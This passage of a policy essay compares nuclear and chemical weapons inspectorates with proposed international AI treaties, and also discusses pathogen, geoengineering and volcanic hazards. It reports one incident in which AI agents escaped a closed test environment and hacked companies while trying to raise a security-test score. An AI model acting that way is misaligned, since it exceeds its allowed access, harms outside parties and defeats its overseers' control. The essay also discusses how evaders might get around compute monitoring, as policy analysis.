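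CIGI's outline leaves the hardest choices to negotiators, including who would sit on the council and how it would vote. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that scientists cannot yet measure the risks reliably. They propose using the most cautious reasonable estimate when experts disagree, so the council could ban a valuable product because of a disputed estimate.

### How MIRI's agency would work

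MIRI's International Superintelligence Agency would have the same three organs as the OPCW. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. They would also give the agency a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days.

The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training, because someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could exceed the training limit only very slowly. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of full speed, which is more realistic, they would need five years.

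MIRI's draft treaty borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its council would have to approve each one by majority vote. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it. The accused state would also have to agree to the inspectors, although the agency would keep lists of people approved in advance. Once the agency called an inspection, the state would have 24 hours to open the site, compared with about five days under the convention.

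Under MIRI's draft treaty, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the 15-member council but no veto. A vote would require at least ten members to attend, so the five could still block any decision by staying away with one other member.

The penalties go far beyond those of any existing agency. A party with "credible evidence" that anyone was trying to build superhuman AI could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the council would review the attack only afterward. This would apply even to states that had never joined, although a treaty cannot remove the rights of a country outside it. MIRI cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training an AI system is not one.

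These penalties would also make governments reluctant to fill in the register honestly. Iran already fears that its reports to the IAEA will help other countries choose bombing targets. Under MIRI's treaty, a government would give the agency the location of its most valuable computers and agree in advance that other members might destroy them.

A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, four times as long as the NPT requires, and give up or destroy its large clusters before leaving. These rules would prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the NPT only if the departing state cooperated.

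### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Inspectors can tell uranium's enrichment level from a speck, but a chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a banned system. The agency would therefore have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were. MIRI suggests measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Where such checks were inadequate, the chips would have to be switched off. Scholefield and colleagues want monitoring devices in the chips themselves, but concede that these need more research and that owners might have to refit or replace existing hardware.

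A trained AI system is also a file that anyone with access can copy. Stealing plutonium leaves the owner with less of it, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Running the copy still takes chips, though far fewer than training the model did.

Better methods also steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this requirement had halved about every eight months since 2012 for language models. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about 27 months, and MIRI's limit would no longer stop it. The requirement could fall faster now that AI does some of the research. The IAEA has never had to revise its 8 kg figure for plutonium for such a reason.

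MIRI's agency could lower its limits immediately, subject to a council vote within 30 days. But it would then have to monitor smaller clusters, which are harder to find. For example, seventeen H100s draw about 12 kilowatts, not much more than a home charger for an electric car.

MIRI would therefore also ban research into making AI training more efficient or spreading it across many small sites. To enforce the ban, the agency could interview researchers and track where they live and work. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted to avoid policing scientists this way. Such policing would be much harder in AI, where researchers need no rare material and many work for private companies.

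Private ownership doesn't have to prevent inspection, since OPCW inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. But the chemical industry could support a ban on weapons that it did not want to sell. MIRI's limit is a twentieth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, so it would stop the leading AI companies from training new versions of their main products. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would restrict them less, because they could continue training after passing an audit.

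Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising rewards for joining. MIRI's proposal would deny chips to countries outside the treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. Denying chips could put strong pressure on countries that import them, but little on a country that can make its own.

### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

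In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) objected that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Software is hard to contain, especially when developers publish it for anyone to download. They also saw no hard evidence that AI could cause a global catastrophe, and thought such fears distracted governments from harms already happening, particularly to minorities and people in poorer countries.

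They would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews new drugs before companies sell them, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. An international agency could gather evidence and help set standards.

Supporters of chip monitoring can only partly answer the point about containment. Inspectors can use chips to control the training of the largest systems, but not the spread of software that people have already copied. A domestic regulator would have the same problem, and its powers would stop at the border.

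The objection about evidence is weaker than it was in 2023. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies while trying to score higher on a security test. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of its system, though not that AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

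*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, defends the analogy on different grounds, arguing that nuclear history can be useful even where AI is different because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the IAEA, but it doesn't justify copying it.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, is more confident in inspection but doubts that anyone would act on the results. Wasil cites Iran and Syria, where inspectors reported breaches but the great powers decided how to respond. An AI agency would depend on those powers in the same way, and several of them would be developing AI themselves.

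Wasil still favors verification, because governments need facts from a source they trust and an AI agreement would have to last only until researchers learned to control advanced systems. That might take 10, 30 or 50 years. This answer is reasonable if the research succeeds before the agreement collapses. Otherwise, the AI race would resume with better chips and little improvement in safety.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

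On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of "automated AI development", in which AI systems build better ones.

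Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, and their request did not mention a treaty or an agency. But any agreed slowdown would require a way to check how other countries were using their chips, and the lack of one is also the main technical gap in the three draft treaties.

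### What governments have backed

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally proposed a treaty for an AI agency with inspectors. The closest to official support is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement published on 21 September. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada and Singapore, signed it, as did the European Commission, but the United States, China and the United Kingdom did not. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the signatories want mandatory testing before release and ask UN members to "consider" a new body that would set standards and verify compliance.

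Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits, the Wall Street Journal reported in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

The American government firmly opposes an international AI agency. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His administration has instead reached an agreement with six AI developers, and may let the industry set up its own regulatory body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

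China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) favors a system centered on the UN and cites the IAEA's mix of inspections and technical help as a useful example. Its writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, but its praise for the IAEA is not an offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers.

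UN members held their first meeting devoted to governing AI in Geneva in July 2026 (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). In September 2025, more than 200 public figures had asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). Less than a month remains, and there is no such agreement. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global one during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

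## What made these agencies work, and what could carry over to other hazards

The same five questions separate the nuclear and chemical inspectorates from the biological and health regimes, which give nobody a right of entry.

| | IAEA | OPCW | Biological Weapons Convention | WHO health regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can staff examine? | Nuclear material, which they can weigh and measure | Declared weapons and chemical plants | Nothing on site; they collect reports | Reports of disease; sites by invitation |
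| Who must consent? | The state, by agreement; it can still shut inspectors out | The state, by joining; it may not refuse a challenge inspection, but nobody has requested one | The suspected state | The affected government |
| What did they detect? | North Korea's false declaration; elsewhere they mostly confirmed what others had revealed | Attacks in Syria, but no secret program through industry inspections | Nothing; a defector exposed the Soviet program | Many outbreaks, often from media reports |
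| What followed a breach? | UN sanctions on some states, nothing for others | Syria lost its vote for five years | The Security Council rejected the one complaint | No penalties |
| Who pays? | Members' dues; about €172 million for safeguards in 2026 | Members' dues; €83 million a year, a quarter of it missing in November 2026 | Parties' dues; about $1.4 million in 2019 | WHO dues and voluntary gifts |

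Inspectors got their best results when they could count what they were inspecting and its owner no longer had much reason to hide it. For example, the United States and Russia let the OPCW watch them destroy nerve agent that neither army needed. Results were much worse when there was nothing to count, as with germs, or when the owner would not cooperate, as in North Korea.

The consequences of a breach depended more on the violator's allies than on the inspectors' work. The IAEA reported both Iran and Syria to the Security Council, but the UN imposed sanctions only on Iran.

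IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* allocates about two-fifths of the €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 to safeguards. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* reports that the United States and China together account for 45% of the agency's budget and have increasingly paid late. Either country can therefore slow inspections by delaying payment, without casting a vote. The UN inspectors in Iraq had their own income from Iraqi oil sales, but a country is unlikely to accept that arrangement unless it has lost a war.

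### What 224 studies found

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest test of whether treaties work. They searched about 24,000 records, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with the co-author Mathieu Poirier. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and 82 of those gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

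The studies measured outcomes as different as tariffs and child labor. To compare them, the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the size of an effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). If a treaty cut emissions by 6% with a standard error of 2%, its Z-statistic would be 3. A Z-statistic shows how clearly a study detected an effect, not how much good the treaty did.

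Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security showed no measurable effect. The UN convention on children's rights was associated with more child labor, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit.

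Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of the four design features the reviewers tested that seemed to help. Enforcement here means a specific consequence, such as a fine or expulsion, that a court or committee can impose. The other three features, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency, made no measurable difference.

That result seems to count against inspectorates, whose work is mostly oversight and transparency. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told his Board in June 2026 that agreements without the agency's verification "do not stand up to scrutiny" (IAEA (2026)). Both could be right, because oversight often means a committee reading governments' own reports, which is very different from measuring plutonium, and an average over many treaties can hide the difference. Fuhrmann and Lupu's study of the NPT, for instance, found a benefit. A treaty's effect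 on something as rare as nuclear war is also hard to measure.

The success of trade treaties may not carry over either. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade partners exchange concessions, so a government that loses out can bring a claim against the one that broke its promise. Exporters will notice an illegal tariff and complain, so monitoring costs little. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai contrasts the nuclear regime, which sends inspectors, with most human rights bodies, which do not. People endangered by a secret weapons laboratory usually don't know that it exists, so inspectors have to look for it.

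Poirier and Hoffman also found that treaties had larger effects when fewer countries negotiated them, and Nautilus quotes Poirier as suggesting fewer than about five. An agency for global hazards needs far more members, but a few governments with the most dangerous laboratories or weapons could agree on strict terms first and invite the others later.

### Unable or unwilling?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose. More often the wording is vague, the government lacks the staff or money, or the required change takes longer than the treaty allows. Such cases call for help and clearer rules rather than punishment. Four years after the ozone protocol, for example, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the listed chemicals, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so.

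Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to a speed limit. Most American drivers exceed the limit by about ten miles an hour, and the police tolerate it because the roads still work. They admit that nobody can verify their assumption that states generally comply, since it is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasion of Kuwait.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states may comply with treaties because they choose treaties that require little of them. They gave the example of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She hears no more wrong notes than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

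A treaty's depth is the extent to which it changes what states would have done without it. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each is tempted to cheat on a deal to lower them. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5%. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cuts get deeper.

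The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is suggestive. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty (SALT II) of 1979 allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. When governments agreed to deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also took away the accused state's power to block a ruling against it. But the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut warheads by about 40% with no provision for punishing violators. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaty. That may be true, but it makes their theory hard to test.

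A large member can disable even strong enforcement. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

Experience with the health regulations mostly supports Chayes and Chayes's argument that states often fail to comply with treaties because they lack the means. Many governments missed the deadline for building laboratories and surveillance because they lacked money and trained people. Russia's delay in destroying its chemical weapons was also partly due to a lack of money, and foreign aid helped.

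Iraq, North Korea and the Soviet germ-weapons program support the argument by Downs and colleagues. All three governments planned their deception, and technical help would not have stopped them. Most of the states with a clean record under the NPT never tried to build a bomb, which makes the treaty's high compliance rate less impressive. The IAEA's Board has found six of about 190 states in breach, so that rate is roughly 97%.

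For catastrophic hazards, the 3% matter most. A road stays fairly safe when many drivers go slightly too fast, but a single secret smallpox program could undo everyone else's restraint. Chayes and Chayes accept that security treaties demand stricter compliance, but they show that patience can work there too. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometers inside its border, where a missile-defense treaty prohibited it. The United States stayed in the treaty, complained for years and tied progress on later arms deals to a solution. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. Holding back a later deal is a mild form of enforcement that works only if the violator wants the deal.

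### Which powers would transfer

Governments would probably accept reporting, standards, peer review and shared laboratories for almost any hazard, since they already accept them for several. These powers mainly help states that want to comply but lack the means.

Reports are the easiest element to copy, but also the easiest to falsify. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely question the scores governments give their own health preparedness. Outside evaluations are voluntary, as is a newer WHO pilot in which governments review one another. Peer review can therefore show willing governments where their defenses are weak, but secretive governments will not volunteer for it.

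Technical standards also carry over well to other hazards because experts can update them without a new treaty. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, adopts safety rules by vote, and governments can often opt out of those they cannot follow. A similar procedure could set common alert levels for volcanoes or safety rules for laboratories.

Laboratory networks may be the most useful feature to copy. The OPCW sends samples from its investigations to at least two laboratories that have passed its tests, so a suspect cannot blame the result on one hostile country. Testing for a virus requires different equipment from testing for a nerve agent, but the procedures for sealing, splitting and tracking samples could stay much the same.

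Material accounting transfers poorly to germs because anyone with a sample can grow more. If an inspector counts 100 vials of a virus in a freezer on Monday and 100 again on Friday, a scientist could have thawed one in between, grown a large culture from it and refilled the vial without changing the count.

New agencies could also give powerful states a stake in them, as the IAEA does. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on its Board go to states with advanced nuclear technology. Similar seats might persuade the countries with the largest biotechnology industries to join, but they would also give votes to some of the governments with the most to hide.

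The three cases below test how far a hypothetical agency could use powers to visit declared sites, make challenge inspections that only a large majority could stop, and publish its findings without permission. The agency would have no army, and any permanent member of the Security Council could still veto sanctions.

### A suspected pathogen laboratory

If a defector reported that a government laboratory in a member state was making a dangerous flu virus more contagious, the agency could demand a challenge inspection. Under the chemical treaty's timetable, inspectors would get inside about five days later. The laboratory could kill the virus in under an hour with an autoclave, the pressurized steam oven that such laboratories use for waste.

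Inspectors would therefore have to look for things that are harder to remove. They could examine the ventilation and animal rooms, compare orders for synthetic DNA with the declared research, and look for genetic traces in drains. With the staff's consent, they could test blood for antibodies to the virus. These checks might show that the laboratory was doing dangerous work, but not whether the government wanted a weapon or a vaccine.

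WHO teams have for years inspected the two laboratories, one American and one Russian, that are allowed to keep the smallpox virus. This is only a small precedent, because checking safety at known sites with the governments' consent is much easier than searching for an undeclared third site.

A treaty could let the agency order a laboratory to suspend its work, but the host government would have to enforce the order. If the problem was poor safety, money and training might solve it. If the problem was a weapons program, the agency could only publish what it knew and turn to the Security Council. After a leak, the agency could coordinate testing, the sharing of samples and the supply of vaccines, as the WHO already tries to do.

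### A state that dims the sun

A country suffering severe heat waves could start spraying sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo also put sulfur dioxide there, and it cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Many governments could afford a spraying program. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a gradual one would cost a little over $2 billion a year in its first 15 years and need about 4,000 flights in its first year.

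One country can change the climate for everyone at modest expense to itself, so the incentive is the reverse of free riding. Economists call this the free-driver problem. Helping that country comply would be pointless, because it would be acting on purpose and might believe it was saving lives.

Detection would be fairly easy at that scale. Satellites can measure the droplets, and research aircraft can sample them. Material accounting would also work quite well, because an agency with access could compare the airfields' sulfur deliveries with the declared amounts. Small experiments would be harder to spot, but they would hardly affect the climate.

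The difficulty is giving the agency authority to issue orders. No treaty directly covers civilian solar geoengineering, so the agency would need a new one, and a state planning to spray could refuse to join. The Security Council could declare the spraying a threat to peace, but any permanent member could veto that.

Even a lawful order to stop spraying could do harm. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so if the program had been offsetting a lot of warming, an abrupt halt would bring that warming back within a few years. Bombing the airfields would have the same effect. After a long program, the agency would do better to negotiate a slow reduction and keep publishing measurements. It could also assess claims from countries that blamed the spraying for a drought, although natural variation in rainfall would make many of them impossible to settle.

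### A large volcanic eruption

An agency could help governments anticipate and survive an eruption, though it could not prevent one. At first, governments would have little reason to cheat.

Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani estimated in 2022 a one in six chance this century of an eruption as large as Tambora's in 1815, which ruined harvests in Europe and North America. An eruption of that size would be much smaller than a super-eruption but could still disrupt food supplies worldwide. Many dangerous volcanoes have few instruments or none. An agency could pay for seismometers and gas sensors, train local scientists and share satellite data. Governments would have to let the equipment in, but they would usually want the warning. Money would solve much of this problem, which is the sort that Chayes and Chayes had in mind.

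ICAO oversees nine regional centers that warn aircraft about volcanic ash. The centers work because airlines and governments all want to avoid losing planes, and the forecasts don't require any country to give up sovereignty. No comparable body exists to organize food supplies if ash and sulfur from an eruption dimmed the sun for two summers.

Governments would also be tempted to cheat on food commitments. In 2007 and 2008 India and Vietnam restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers, and the world price of rice roughly tripled within months. After a failed harvest, many more governments would face the same pressure. A treaty could forbid export bans in advance, which might be one of the "circuit-breaker" actions that Stauffer and colleagues want planners to identify before a disaster spreads. But this would be a deep commitment in the sense Downs and colleagues use, because governments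 would most want to break it when it applied. Enforcing it through retaliation would mean withholding food from a country already short of it.

Governments would find it easier to honor an agreement on a shared food reserve, since they would fill it in good years and could store it in several countries. Rhodes and Kemp point out that global cooling and damaged infrastructure would have similar effects whether they followed an eruption, an asteroid strike or a nuclear war. One food plan could therefore cover all three, although only the prevention of nuclear war requires arms inspectors.
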